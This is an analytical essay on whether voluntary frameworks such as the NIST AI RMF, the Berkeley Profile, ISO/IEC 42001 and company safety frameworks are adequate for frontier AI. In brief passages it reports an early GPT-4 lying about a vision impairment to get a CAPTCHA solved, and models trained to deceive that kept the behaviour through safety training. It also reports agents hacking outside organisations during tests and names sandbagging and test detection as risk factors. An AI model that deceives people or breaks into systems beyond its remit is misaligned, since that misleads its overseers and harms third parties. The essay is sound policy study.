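# Are voluntary risk-management standards like the NIST AI RMF adequate for frontier general-purpose AI?

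## What the NIST framework asks and what "voluntary" means

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a voluntary guide meant to help organisations that build, buy or use artificial intelligence manage its many risks, in any sector and for any use (NIST, 2023). The US Congress called for it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Department of Commerce agency that works on measurement and technical standards, released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023, after three workshops and two public drafts.

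A company that screens job applicants with software can use the NIST framework, and so can a company that trains a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A general-purpose model learns from broad data, and people can adapt it to many different tasks. A biased hiring tool does real harm, but a frontier model might do far more by helping someone attack a power grid or make a pathogen. Whether voluntary guidance is adequate for the few companies that build frontier models depends largely on what kind of document the guidance is.

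### Guidance on a process

A risk-management standard describes how an organisation should find, judge and deal with the things that could go wrong. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the framework's opening chapter, defines risk as a combination of how probable an event is and how bad its consequences would be. A tiny chance of mass death and a large chance of a small financial loss both count as risks. The aim is for a company to write both down, compare them, and decide what to do.

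Nobody can test an AI model against the AI RMF, because the framework doesn't specify any property that a model must have. By contrast, if a food-safety rule caps the lead in baby food, an inspector can buy a jar and test it. With the AI RMF, an outsider could at most check whether the company put someone in charge, ran tests and recorded the results. A company could do all of that conscientiously and still release a dangerous model, if it had decided to accept the danger.

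*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) compares the NIST framework with the EU's AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001. The AI Act is binding law that sets requirements for AI systems and for the firms that supply or use them. ISO/IEC 42001 is an optional international standard for a company's management system, but an accredited body can certify a company against it and then audit the company every year. The NIST framework has no certification, so a company that says it "follows the AI RMF" is giving its own description of its practices.

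NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary by design. An appendix lists the attributes NIST aimed for, including "voluntary", "non-prescriptive" and "law- and regulation-agnostic". Companies that adopt the framework may also choose which parts to use, according to their needs and resources, and take them in almost any order. Some laws refer to the framework and give it legal weight, but NIST itself imposes no penalty for ignoring it.

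### One risk through the four functions

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the working part of the framework into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. The functions are divided into 19 categories, which are broad outcomes, and the categories into 72 subcategories, which are narrower outcomes. For example, Manage 2.4, the fourth subcategory of the second category under Manage, is about having a way to switch off a system that does not work as intended.

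Following a single risk through the framework makes it more concrete. Suppose a developer plans a model that will be very good at writing code, and the same skill could help an attacker write malicious software.

Govern covers who makes decisions and by what rules, starting before any particular model is developed. The developer would set up a process for matching its precautions to its risk tolerance (Govern 1.3), make executives responsible for decisions about development and deployment (Govern 2.3), and establish practices for testing, spotting incidents and sharing information (Govern 4.3). For malware, the developer might give a named executive the power to hold back a release.

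Under Map, the developer works out what the model is for and what else people might do with it. It documents its risk tolerance (Map 1.5), which here would mean stating how much help to attackers it is prepared to risk. It also documents how likely and how large each impact is (Map 5.1), using the expected use of the model, past uses of similar systems, public incident reports, outside feedback or other data. Most of this evidence is about the past. If the model can do something that no earlier model could, incident reports will offer little evidence and the likelihood will be partly a guess. NIST still expects the developer to know enough by the end of Map to make a first decision on whether to go ahead.

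Measure covers testing. The developer chooses methods, starting with the most significant risks, and records any risk that it will not or cannot measure (Measure 1.1). For example, it might test the model on hacking exercises, or have security experts try to extract working malware from it with the safeguards switched on. People who did not build the system should take part in regular assessments, but they can be the company's own staff (Measure 1.3). The most demanding line in the Core is that the developer should demonstrate that the system is safe and that the remaining risk does not exceed the developer's risk tolerance (Measure 2.6). NIST does not specify which hacking exercises to use, how hard the experts should try, or what score would be worrying.

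Under the Manage function, the developer uses the results to decide whether development or deployment should proceed (Manage 1.1) and to plan a response to each high-priority risk. The options NIST gives are to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept the risk (Manage 1.3). The developer could block requests for malware, offer the full model only to vetted customers, or keep the model in-house. After release it would monitor use (Manage 4.1) and tell the relevant parties, including affected communities, about incidents (Manage 4.3). Manage 1.4 fits this example badly because it covers documenting the remaining risks to those who acquire or use the system, and a hospital locked out of its records by ransomware does neither. Map 5 does cover such victims, since it includes impacts on organisations and society generally.

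A developer that did all this seriously would be much better prepared than one that did none of it, because it would have thought about malware before release, tested for it, and kept a way to shut the model off. But the framework also allows developers to respond to a risk by accepting it. If two companies got identical test results and only one released its model, both could truthfully say they had followed the framework.

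### The Generative AI Profile

Because the Core is general, NIST uses profiles to adapt it to a particular technology, use or sector. NIST's *AI RMF Profiles* (2023) describes several types. A use-case profile covers one application, such as hiring. A temporal profile records either how an organisation manages its risks now or how it wants to manage them, and comparing the two shows the gaps. A cross-sectoral profile covers models or activities found in many industries.

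The Generative AI Profile, which NIST released on 26 July 2024 as NIST AI 600-1, is cross-sectoral. It covers systems that produce text, images, code and the like, and DLA Piper (2024), a law firm, counts twelve risks in it that generative AI either creates or makes worse. They are a mixed collection:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) information or capabilities
- confabulation, or confidently stated falsehoods
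- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias and homogenisation
- human-AI configuration, which includes people relying on a system too much
- information integrity, which includes disinformation
- information security
- intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- value chain and component integration, meaning problems that come in with other firms' data or software

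NIST suggests more than 200 actions for these risks and links each action to a subcategory of the Core. The malware example falls under information security, which includes the possibility that generative AI could make offensive hacking easier. Some of the actions go beyond the Core. Under Govern 1.3, NIST suggests that developers of highly capable models write a test plan and a response policy for CBRN and offensive cyber capabilities before they develop the model. It also suggests a plan for halting a system that poses unacceptable risk.

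The Profile covers some severe risks from frontier models, mostly those involving weapons and hacking. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024), NIST accepts that much of the information relevant to weapons is already public, but warns that language models could help people without scientific training to analyse and combine it. NIST also singles out specialised tools for chemical and biological design as a further concern. None of the Profile's twelve areas, however, deals with a model that deceives its developers or escapes their control. NIST included only risks for which there was already empirical evidence, and left out speculative ones from more advanced future systems. That limit is defensible in guidance for every business with a chatbot, but it suits frontier developers less well because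 they are building the more advanced systems. Researchers at UC Berkeley have written a separate profile, the Berkeley Profile, specifically for those developers.

### What NIST leaves to the company

NIST claims fairly little for its framework. It warns that experts do not agree on reliable ways to measure AI risk, that companies can game or oversimplify the measurements, and that laboratory results may not hold in real-world use. It adds that failing to measure a risk does not show that the risk is low. In 2023, NIST left the question of whether the framework works to future evaluations and encouraged users to check for themselves in the meantime. Organisations also need accountability, a suitable culture and the right incentives to manage risk effectively, and NIST states that using the AI RMF will not provide these on its own.

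Two consecutive subsections of the framework seem to conflict over how much risk is acceptable. In one, NIST writes that the AI RMF "does not prescribe risk tolerance", which it defines as an organisation's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives. Where no established guidelines exist, the organisation should define a reasonable tolerance for itself. In the other, NIST advises organisations to safely stop developing and releasing a system that poses unacceptable risks until those risks can be "sufficiently managed". Its examples are cases where significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already happening, or "catastrophic risks are present".

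The statements are compatible only because the advice to stop is so vague. NIST's definition of risk includes probability, but NIST doesn't specify how probable a catastrophe must be for the risk to count as "present". Counting any chance above zero would halt all frontier model development, while requiring that a catastrophe be likely would halt almost none. The sensible reading lies somewhere in between, so a company needs a threshold, or risk tolerance, which NIST declines to provide. The company faces the same problem when deciding whether the risk is "sufficiently managed" to resume development.

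The advice applies to development as well as deployment, which matters if a model could do damage before its release. It also implies that some risks could justify stopping, so critics can hold a company that publicly adopts the framework to that principle. But the sentence is in the explanatory first part of the document. The nearest equivalent in the Core, Manage 1.1, leaves the company to decide whether to proceed and states no condition under which it must not.

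### The revision

NIST calls the framework a living document and had planned a formal review with outside input by 2028. Before that review, the White House used its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 to tell NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST notes the order on its online copy of the framework and adds, "A revised version is in progress". Its overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, also describes version 1.0 as under revision. As of December 2026, NIST has not published the new version, so the January 2023 text still stands.

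The likely cuts are to Govern 3, which gives priority to workforce diversity, and Map 1.2, which mentions demographic diversity. Measure 2.12, on the environmental impact of training models, may also be cut. Every subcategory in the malware example could stay unchanged. NIST announces no addition on frontier models in its notice.

NIST's work on highly capable models appears in other documents. These now use "SI", for superintelligence, instead of "AI" because of a September 2026 executive order. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes the order. The change is one of vocabulary and implies nothing about what the systems can do. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), last updated on 30 September 2026, still uses the framework's old name.

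On 24 November, NIST opened a draft for public comment, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from having the model, so the draft is close to what the malware developer needed but did not find under Measure. Earlier that month, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on handling attacks, misuse and malfunctions, with new resources for model developers among the ideas for future work. Both are separate from the AI RMF. NIST's announced addition to the framework is a profile for critical infrastructure, which was at the concept-note stage in April (NIST, 2026). It is for the infrastructure's operators, who use AI systems, not for the companies that train frontier models.

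### Three meanings of "adequate"

People who argue over whether voluntary standards are adequate can easily talk past one another, because the word covers three different claims.

One claim is that the guidance is detailed enough. In the malware case, a well-meaning developer would learn from it what to test for and what results should delay a release. Another is that companies follow the guidance. Here, that would mean the developer ran the tests and held the model back when the results were bad. The third is that someone can act when a company does not follow the guidance, by blocking the release, imposing a fine or awarding damages.

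Whether the guidance is adequate, whether companies follow it, and whether anyone can enforce it are separate questions. Companies might follow guidance that is too vague to protect anyone, or ignore excellent guidance. If a legislature made the AI RMF compulsory as written, a company with a very high risk tolerance would still comply. The framework gives nobody the power to act against a company, and it does not require companies to report information that would show outsiders whether they follow it. Whether the guidance says enough is harder to judge from the text, because NIST meant profiles to supply the detail that the Core lacks.

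## Whether the guidance is specific enough for frontier models

The Berkeley Profile, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman et al., 2025), is meant to supply that detail for frontier developers. It goes through NIST's Core one subcategory at a time and adds advice for companies that train large general-purpose models. Most of its eight authors worked at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. Version 1.0 came out in 2023 and version 1.1 in January 2025. The frontier models it uses as examples, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now several generations old, but little of the advice depends on them.

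The Profile is meant for these developers whether they sell access to a model, publish its weights (the learned numbers that make it work) for anyone to download, or keep it for their own staff. It covers in-house models because anyone with access can misuse them. Barrett and colleagues also hope that evaluators and regulators will use the Profile to judge how well developers follow good practice.

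Barrett and colleagues had several reasons for thinking that general guidance needed adapting. The maker of a hiring tool can list most of what might go wrong because the tool has one job. Other companies build a general-purpose model into products in many sectors, so one flaw can show up in all of them at once. Large models also turn out to have abilities and weaknesses that nobody planned. Some risks arise during training, when only the original developer can deal with them. Barrett and colleagues therefore want deeper assessments, over longer time horizons and at more points in a model's life.

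They treat nine steps as the minimum:

1. Check all the other steps when deciding whether to go ahead with a major stage of development or deployment (Manage 1.1).
2. Take responsibility for the risk work that the company is better placed to do than its customers or suppliers (Govern 2.1).
3. Set risk-tolerance thresholds that prevent unacceptable risks (Map 1.5).
4. Identify foreseeable uses, misuses and impacts (Map 1.1).
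5. Identify whether the model could lead to significant, severe or catastrophic impacts (Map 5.1).
6. Use red-teams, meaning testers who play the part of an attacker, to look for dangerous capabilities and weaknesses (Measure 1.1).
7. Track important risks even if nobody can measure them yet (Measure 1.1 and 3.2).
8. Apply controls throughout the model's life, such as independent audits and gradual scaling (Manage 1.3, 2.3 and 2.4).
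9. Report what could cause harm to people inside and outside the company (Govern 4.2).

Even these are recommendations. In the Profile, "should" marks what the researchers advise, and no one checks whether a company has done it.

### What the Profile adds to NIST's wording

On risk tolerance (Map 1.5), NIST asks only that a company determine and document how much risk it will accept. Barrett and colleagues say the company's policy should rule out "risks with substantial probability of inadequately mitigated significant, severe, or catastrophic outcomes". The threshold can be a number, a description or both, and should reflect widely shared ideas of what is unacceptable for users and society, not just the company's own appetite for risk. One of their examples is a policy against building an AI agent that could cause physical or psychological harm and has a substantial chance of not following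 human intentions, if the developer can't adequately prevent or detect the problem. For frontier models, they suggest leaving a margin of safety between the worst plausible failure and the threshold, as engineers do in other fields.

In Map 5.1, NIST asks for the likelihood and magnitude of each impact. For severe impacts, Barrett and colleagues want magnitude to weigh heavily in prioritizing risks, especially when the harm would be irreversible. They ask developers to rate impacts on a scale with explicit criteria for "severe" and "catastrophic", and they list factors that raise a model's rating. Some are familiar, such as help with weapons or the same failure across many hospitals and power stations. Others are missing from NIST's Generative AI Profile, including a model's ability to deceive people, improve its own code, tell whether it is being tested, and underperform in a test on purpose.

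NIST's profile leaves out speculative risks, but Barrett and colleagues cite evidence of deception that predates it. In a test of an early GPT-4, the model got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep bots out) by claiming to have a vision impairment. The testers had told it to seek power but had not told it to lie. In another experiment, Anthropic researchers trained models to deceive, and standard safety training then failed to remove the behaviour. Both set-ups were artificial, so they don't show how often deception would occur in ordinary use, but they make it hard to call the risk purely speculative.

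After the rating, a developer can also estimate harm in deaths or lost years of healthy life to find which scenarios are ten or a hundred times worse than others. Barrett and colleagues left a scoring system for the factors to a possible later version, so developers know which factors make a model more hazardous but not by how much.

The red-teaming guidance (Measure 1.1) is much more concrete. NIST lets developers pick their methods, but Barrett and colleagues name things to test for, including help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, self-replication and manipulation. They recommend independent testers where appropriate, who should test an early version of the model and then the final one, because the last stages of training can introduce new problems. If the company plans to publish the weights, the testers should try retraining the model to see whether its safeguards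 survive. The Profile also cites Anthropic's estimate that experts may need more than 100 hours with a model to understand what it can do in one field, and warns that shallow testing creates false confidence.

From this, the developer worried about malware in the earlier example would know whom to hire, when to give them access and roughly for how long, but it still wouldn't know what result should stop the release.

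That decision falls under Manage 1.1, where NIST asks the company to determine whether to proceed. Barrett and colleagues want the company to decide this before major investments as well as before release. They say it should consider misuse along with the intended purpose, ask what perverse behaviour the training objective might reward, and apply its thresholds from Map 1.5. They also place NIST's advice to stop when "catastrophic risks are present" beside the go/no-go decision, which NIST did not do. This is an improvement, but like NIST, they don't define "present".

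Elsewhere the Profile gives numbers. Under Manage 1.3, Barrett and colleagues suggest increasing the computing power used for training by a factor of no more than about three at each step, with tests after each step. To reach 27 times its previous computing power, a company would have to pause and test at 3 times and 9 times. This gives it a chance to notice a dangerous ability while that ability is still weak. An outsider with access to the company's records could check whether it had done this, but there is no equally checkable guidance on the amount of risk.

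### Two developers and one catastrophe

The guidance leaves developers room to set very different risk tolerances. Suppose two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, each worry that someone will use its model in an attack that kills 10,000 people. Alder documents a tolerance of 1 in 1,000 a year for such an attack, while Birch documents 1 in 1,000,000.

At the limits of their risk tolerance, Alder accepts an average of 10 deaths a year and Birch an average of one death a century. The difference matters more if other companies set similar limits. If ten companies each ran Alder's level of risk for ten years, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one such attack would be about 9.5%, compared with about 0.01% at Birch's level.

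Both companies satisfy NIST's version of Map 1.5, since each has set a risk tolerance and written it down. NIST wants the tolerance to be reasonable, and most people would probably find Alder's unreasonable, but Alder decides for itself whether it is.

The Berkeley text makes Alder's position harder to defend. Alder has to exclude risks with a "substantial probability" of catastrophe, but it could reply that 0.1% is not substantial, and no definition in the Profile contradicts that. The advice to consider what society finds unacceptable would give it more trouble, because Alder would need to explain why outsiders should accept a risk that brings them little benefit. Still, Alder only has to let those views inform its threshold, so it could consider them and keep the threshold at 0.1%.

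The margin of safety might change a decision. Suppose Alder's best estimate of the risk from a new model is 1 in 5,000, but 1 in 500 is also plausible. Alder would release the model if it compared only its best estimate with its tolerance, but would hold the model back if it added a margin wide enough to cover the 1 in 500 figure. However, Barrett and colleagues ask developers only to "consider" a margin, and they don't say how wide it should be.

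So Alder can probably follow both documents and keep its tolerance. The Profile adds questions that Alder ought to be able to answer, and critics can ask them if Alder publishes the number.

### The 2023 trial and the profile for agents

The Berkeley researchers tested the guidance on GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, which were leading models in 2023. In *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2023) rated how fully each step was fulfilled for each model as High, Medium or Low, or as Unclear when they found too little information.

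The trial used only public information and applied the guidance after the fact, whereas a developer would apply it while building the model. An "Unclear" rating could therefore mean that the developer had done careful work without publishing it, or had done no work at all. A "High" rating meant that the developer seemed to have carried out a step, but the model might still have been risky. The trial suggests that outsiders can use the guidance to grade a company, at least roughly. It could not test whether developers who follow the guidance end up with safer models, because that would require comparing them with developers who don't.

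In February 2026, five of the same researchers and a new co-author published a 67-page profile for AI agents, which plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision. According to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026), the profile grades autonomy from L0 (direct human control) to L5 (the user only watches), calls for emergency shutdown and full activity logs at the top two levels, and covers harms that appear only when several agents interact. The researchers concede that many methods for measuring these risks are underdeveloped.

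### The Berkeley researchers' own verdict

Barrett and colleagues, who wrote the Profile, don't think it is enough. They describe it as part of "soft law", meaning norms that developers have some incentive to follow and that regulators can draw on when they write binding rules. In their 2023 article, they called for more standards for general-purpose models (including criteria for unacceptable risk), a legal duty on developers to follow those standards, and regulators with the authority and resources to enforce that duty. They cited the leadership crisis at OpenAI that November as a sign of how fragile a voluntary commitment is when it depends on a company's current executives.

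Three of them had made a similar case to US and EU policymakers. CITRIS's *Nonnecke co-authors policy brief on AI risk management standards* summarises their proposals, which also include sufficient testing before release and penalties for companies that don't comply.

By June 2025, Newman, Raman and colleagues had shifted their emphasis to who sets the limits. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (2025), they argued that private companies must not be the only ones to decide what is "safe enough", noting that food and drug makers are not the sole judges of their own products. They also described a separate Berkeley paper that recommends thresholds in eight areas, from cyber attacks to deception. These thresholds partly fill the gap in Map 1.5, but a developer can follow the Profile without adopting any of them.

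Most of this argument is about enforcement, so better guidance wouldn't resolve it. But calling for criteria for unacceptable risk amounts to admitting that the text itself is incomplete.

### What an ISO certificate shows

ISO/IEC 42001 involves an outside check, which the NIST framework lacks, but that check covers the company's management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines through which it runs its AI work. Dhiman counts 38 controls in the standard, grouped under nine objectives. A company must assess its risks and any large effects a system could have on people or society. A certificate typically lasts three years.

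The certificate is stronger evidence that the company has a working system for managing AI than the company's own statement that it "follows the AI RMF". But the company decides what the system covers, as IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* explains. A buyer would have to check whether it includes the team that trains frontier models or only, say, the team that runs a customer-service chatbot.

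Even with the widest scope, the auditor examines the organisation. Dhiman notes that the standard leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to context, contracts or the law. Alder and Birch could both hold certificates even though their risk tolerances differ by a factor of a thousand. Each could also release several models before its certificate expired, and none of those models would need to pass a safety test set by ISO.

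ISO/IEC 23894 is closer to the NIST framework. It adapts ISO 31000, the general standard for risk management, to AI. Barrett and colleagues describe both it and the AI RMF as generic voluntary guidance, and wrote their Profile to supplement either one.

More prescriptive standards exist. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* treats ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI RMF as foundations, which standards such as AIUC-1 put into operation. AIUC-1 comes from a private company, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and covers the security, safety and reliability of AI agents that businesses use. Prescriptive standards are easier to write for these agents because a business that deploys one to handle refunds knows what a failure looks like, while a frontier developer has to consider uses that nobody has thought of yet.

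### Whether a standard could say "safe enough"

Critics object that these documents all govern process and that none determines whether a particular model should be released. Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, argues that a company can comply fully with the NIST framework and still not know whether its system is safe enough for a hospital or a power grid. He says ISO certification shows that a company followed the right procedures but does not give it permission to run a system. He contrasts this with aviation, where regulators issue airworthiness certificates.

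The comparison is slightly unfair, because aviation relies on process standards as well. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) says that risk-management standards in aviation and medical devices have well-developed terms and practices that AI companies could borrow. But Saparning is right on the central point that aviation has both kinds of rule, while the NIST framework, the Berkeley Profile and the ISO standards supply only process standards.

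The usual reply is that nobody knows how to write the missing rule. Governments, companies and researchers have discussed thresholds for years, but Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, found that it is still unclear which ones would be appropriate. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguishes two kinds. A capability threshold is an ability that would make a model too risky. A risk threshold, which is more principled but harder to use, directly states how much risk is too much. For example, it might say that a model must not raise the chance of a certain amount of damage from cybercrime by more than a set number of percentage points.

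It would take about 3,000 years of operation without a catastrophe to be 95% confident, from experience alone, that one happens less than once in 1,000 years of operation. For Birch's tolerance, it would take about three million years. Any figure Alder or Birch produces will therefore rest on models and expert judgement, and two honest teams' estimates could easily differ by a factor of ten or more.

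This is a good argument against putting a precise probability into a standard in 2026, but a weaker one against setting any limit, since companies already set capability thresholds with the tests they have. In March 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for cyber attacks. Newman and colleagues welcomed the disclosure but found it "chilling" that Google alone had decided how to set the threshold, whether the model had crossed it and what to do next. If Google can set a threshold with current tests, a standards body can too, though it might set it badly and would have to keep revising it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that AI risk standards date from before general-purpose models and that their publishers update them less often than companies update their own policies.

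A standard could also specify what happens when the measurements are poor. Barrett (2023), in *Future Proof?*, acknowledged that standards still needed better methods, for instance for understanding how a model reaches its outputs. He advised keeping track of whatever developers can't yet assess and choosing safeguards that don't depend heavily on it. A stricter rule would bar developers from releasing a model unless they can show that the risk is below the limit. That would hold back some safe models, a drawback that will matter more to people who expect large benefits from AI than to people who fear a catastrophe.

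Better measurement wouldn't remove that disagreement. If Alder and Birch could measure risk perfectly and found that a model carried a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, Alder would still release it and Birch would not. Saparning's own proposal has the same gap, because it scores a system on five dimensions but leaves each jurisdiction to set the passing scores. The lack of agreed measurements explains why NIST gives no number for acceptable risk, but not why the company should choose it when most of the people who would bear the risk are outside the company.

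## Whether companies keep voluntary commitments

NIST lets each company decide how much risk to accept, so the adequacy of its framework depends heavily on whether companies stick to what they decide. That is hard to find out, partly because companies can fall short in several ways. Suppose a company called Alder announces that it will test its models for hacking skills before release. A precise commitment would also name the tests and the score that would delay a release. To keep it, Alder would have to run the tests and accept the delay if the score was bad. For outsiders to verify this, Alder would have to publish the results or let someone in to look. Alder might test carefully without telling anyone, or publish a detailed policy and drop it once a competitor got ahead.

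Two studies provide partial evidence on whether AI companies keep voluntary commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues looked for public evidence that companies had done what they promised the US government, so the scores depend on both what companies did and what they let outsiders see. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded what companies write in their safety policies. Both studies are only indirect evidence about the NIST AI RMF, because they examine other voluntary promises and don't measure the framework's effect on the risk from frontier models.

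### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three other companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to:

- test their models with red-teams
- share information about risks with governments and one another
- protect the weights of unreleased models
- reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities
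- help people recognise AI-generated content
- report publicly on what their models can and can't do
- research risks to society
- use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer

To score these promises, Wang and colleagues divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. The promise to protect weights became three indicators: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, whether it has a programme for detecting insider threats, and whether it limits which staff can access the weights. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 if they didn't. The researchers used information available by the end of 2024 and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analyses.

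The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average is a little misleading for frontier models because the signatories included companies such as Adobe and Salesforce, which are not known for building them. The six highest scorers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Each scored at least 60%, and all were members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

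Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. If real, this gap is serious, because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Only about eight of the 48 scores (three indicators for each of 16 companies) were positive. Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. The other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) averaged slightly over half.

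But a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything. A company with a good programme for catching insiders might keep quiet about it to avoid helping thieves, and it would get the same score as a company with no programme. Some companies may also lack the authority to disclose what they have shared with governments. Other zeros reflect a poor fit between the commitment and the company, since a firm that mostly doesn't develop models has few weights to guard.

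Wang and colleagues acknowledge all this and defend their method on the grounds that the companies made their promises publicly and say they support transparency. They also think companies could reveal more without disadvantage to themselves. That seems right for at least some of the indicators, since a company can say that it has an insider-threat programme without explaining how to evade it.

The scores may overstate what companies did, because the evidence came from the companies themselves and a modest effort earns full marks on a yes-or-no indicator. Companies also got credit for things they would have done anyway. For example, a developer that already had a red team in 2022 could keep the red-teaming promise without changing anything.

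Much of this uncertainty comes from how the White House and the companies set up the commitments. Wang and colleagues found that nobody set up a way to monitor whether companies implemented them or to tell the public. The July version of the commitments also covered only models more powerful overall than the current industry frontier, so a company that released a model slightly behind the leader's could argue that they didn't apply. The September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state their goal and what evidence would show that a company has met it, that the promises fit each company's role, and that companies publish a report on what they did, perhaps six months later.

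### What companies promise in their own frameworks

After a 2024 AI summit in Seoul, twelve companies published longer commitments of their own, called frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they identify, assess and limit severe risks from their models. These frameworks are the closest thing to a public record of the decisions that NIST leaves to developers, and California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice now give them some legal weight.

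Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from established risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. In the March 2026 version of the study, Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among its peers on every criterion would score 51%.

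| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with every best practice among peers |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |

The 51% is more informative than the 18%. A low score against the standards of the nuclear industry might only mean that AI risk management is young, and Stelling and colleagues accept that this is part of the explanation. But the 51% consists entirely of commitments that some AI company has already put in writing, so it's hard to argue that any one of them is impractical. (Keeping all of them at once might be harder, and writing them down is cheap.)

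On risk analysis, even a company that copied the best of its peers would score only 28%, which fits the complaint that nobody yet knows how to measure these risks well. On governance, the same company would score 75%, while the median company scores 20%. Companies can appoint a risk officer or an internal auditor without new science, so the difficulty of measuring risks doesn't explain the governance gap.

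All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Many of their thresholds depend on words such as "severe" and "acceptable", without a measurable condition. Alder would probably outscore every real company in the study on this point because its tolerance, though reckless, states a probability and a severity.

Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, in which people inside the company check whether it follows its own rules. Most also scored zero on having an executive dedicated to risk, and only Anthropic documented a similar position. Without such an executive, the people who want to launch a model may also judge whether it meets the policy.

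Some companies have also weakened their commitments without a clear justification. A company can have good reasons for a change, for instance if a test turns out to measure the wrong thing. But without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell whether a change was justified. This matters a great deal for voluntary policies, because a company that is about to break a commitment can rewrite it instead. Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors, so if one lowers its standards, the others may have grounds to do the same.

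Most of the companies scored near zero on looking for risks they hadn't already thought of. For the risk of losing control of a model, they typically described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they would use. NIST's Generative AI Profile leaves out this risk too, so the companies' policies do little to fill that gap.

Stelling and colleagues graded documents rather than conduct, so a careless company with an elaborate policy would outscore a careful one with a short policy. They scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and some of the scoring required judgement. The benchmark is also demanding, because aviation and nuclear power had decades of accidents to learn from.

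The wording of a commitment affects whether anyone can check that a company kept it. Most of the frameworks use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development. A company that says it may consider a pause has kept its word whether it pauses or not. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks currently work better as tools for companies to improve their own practices than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account.

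The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio prepared for governments, notes that more companies now have such frameworks. But it says that most AI risk management is still voluntary and that there is limited evidence of how well it works in practice.

### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

In 2026, several companies disclosed failures that scoring their documents would not have predicted. New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all admitted their models had hacked outside organisations during what were supposed to be controlled tests. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* traces the latest push for safety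 to that incident, and cites a *New York Times* report that security concerns among OpenAI staff had gone unheeded months earlier.

OpenAI scored highest in the study of the 2023 commitments. That score is compatible with the break-in, because the study covered disclosures only up to the end of 2024 and the break-in came later. But the agents did the damage while OpenAI was testing them, and both the 2023 commitments and the Berkeley Profile call for testing for dangerous capabilities. An indicator that records whether a company tests its models doesn't measure whether the company keeps them contained during the tests.

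On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. All of these companies except xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, had signed the 2023 commitments. Stan (2026) reported in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but didn't sign. Both were among the six highest scorers on the 2023 commitments, so the new accord doesn't cover two companies with a record of taking such promises fairly seriously.

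The accord is less than 400 words long. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of it. Each company agrees to four things:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cyber, biological and chemical threats, and that stop models from hacking systems in unintended ways
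- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended"
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the work and receives the reports

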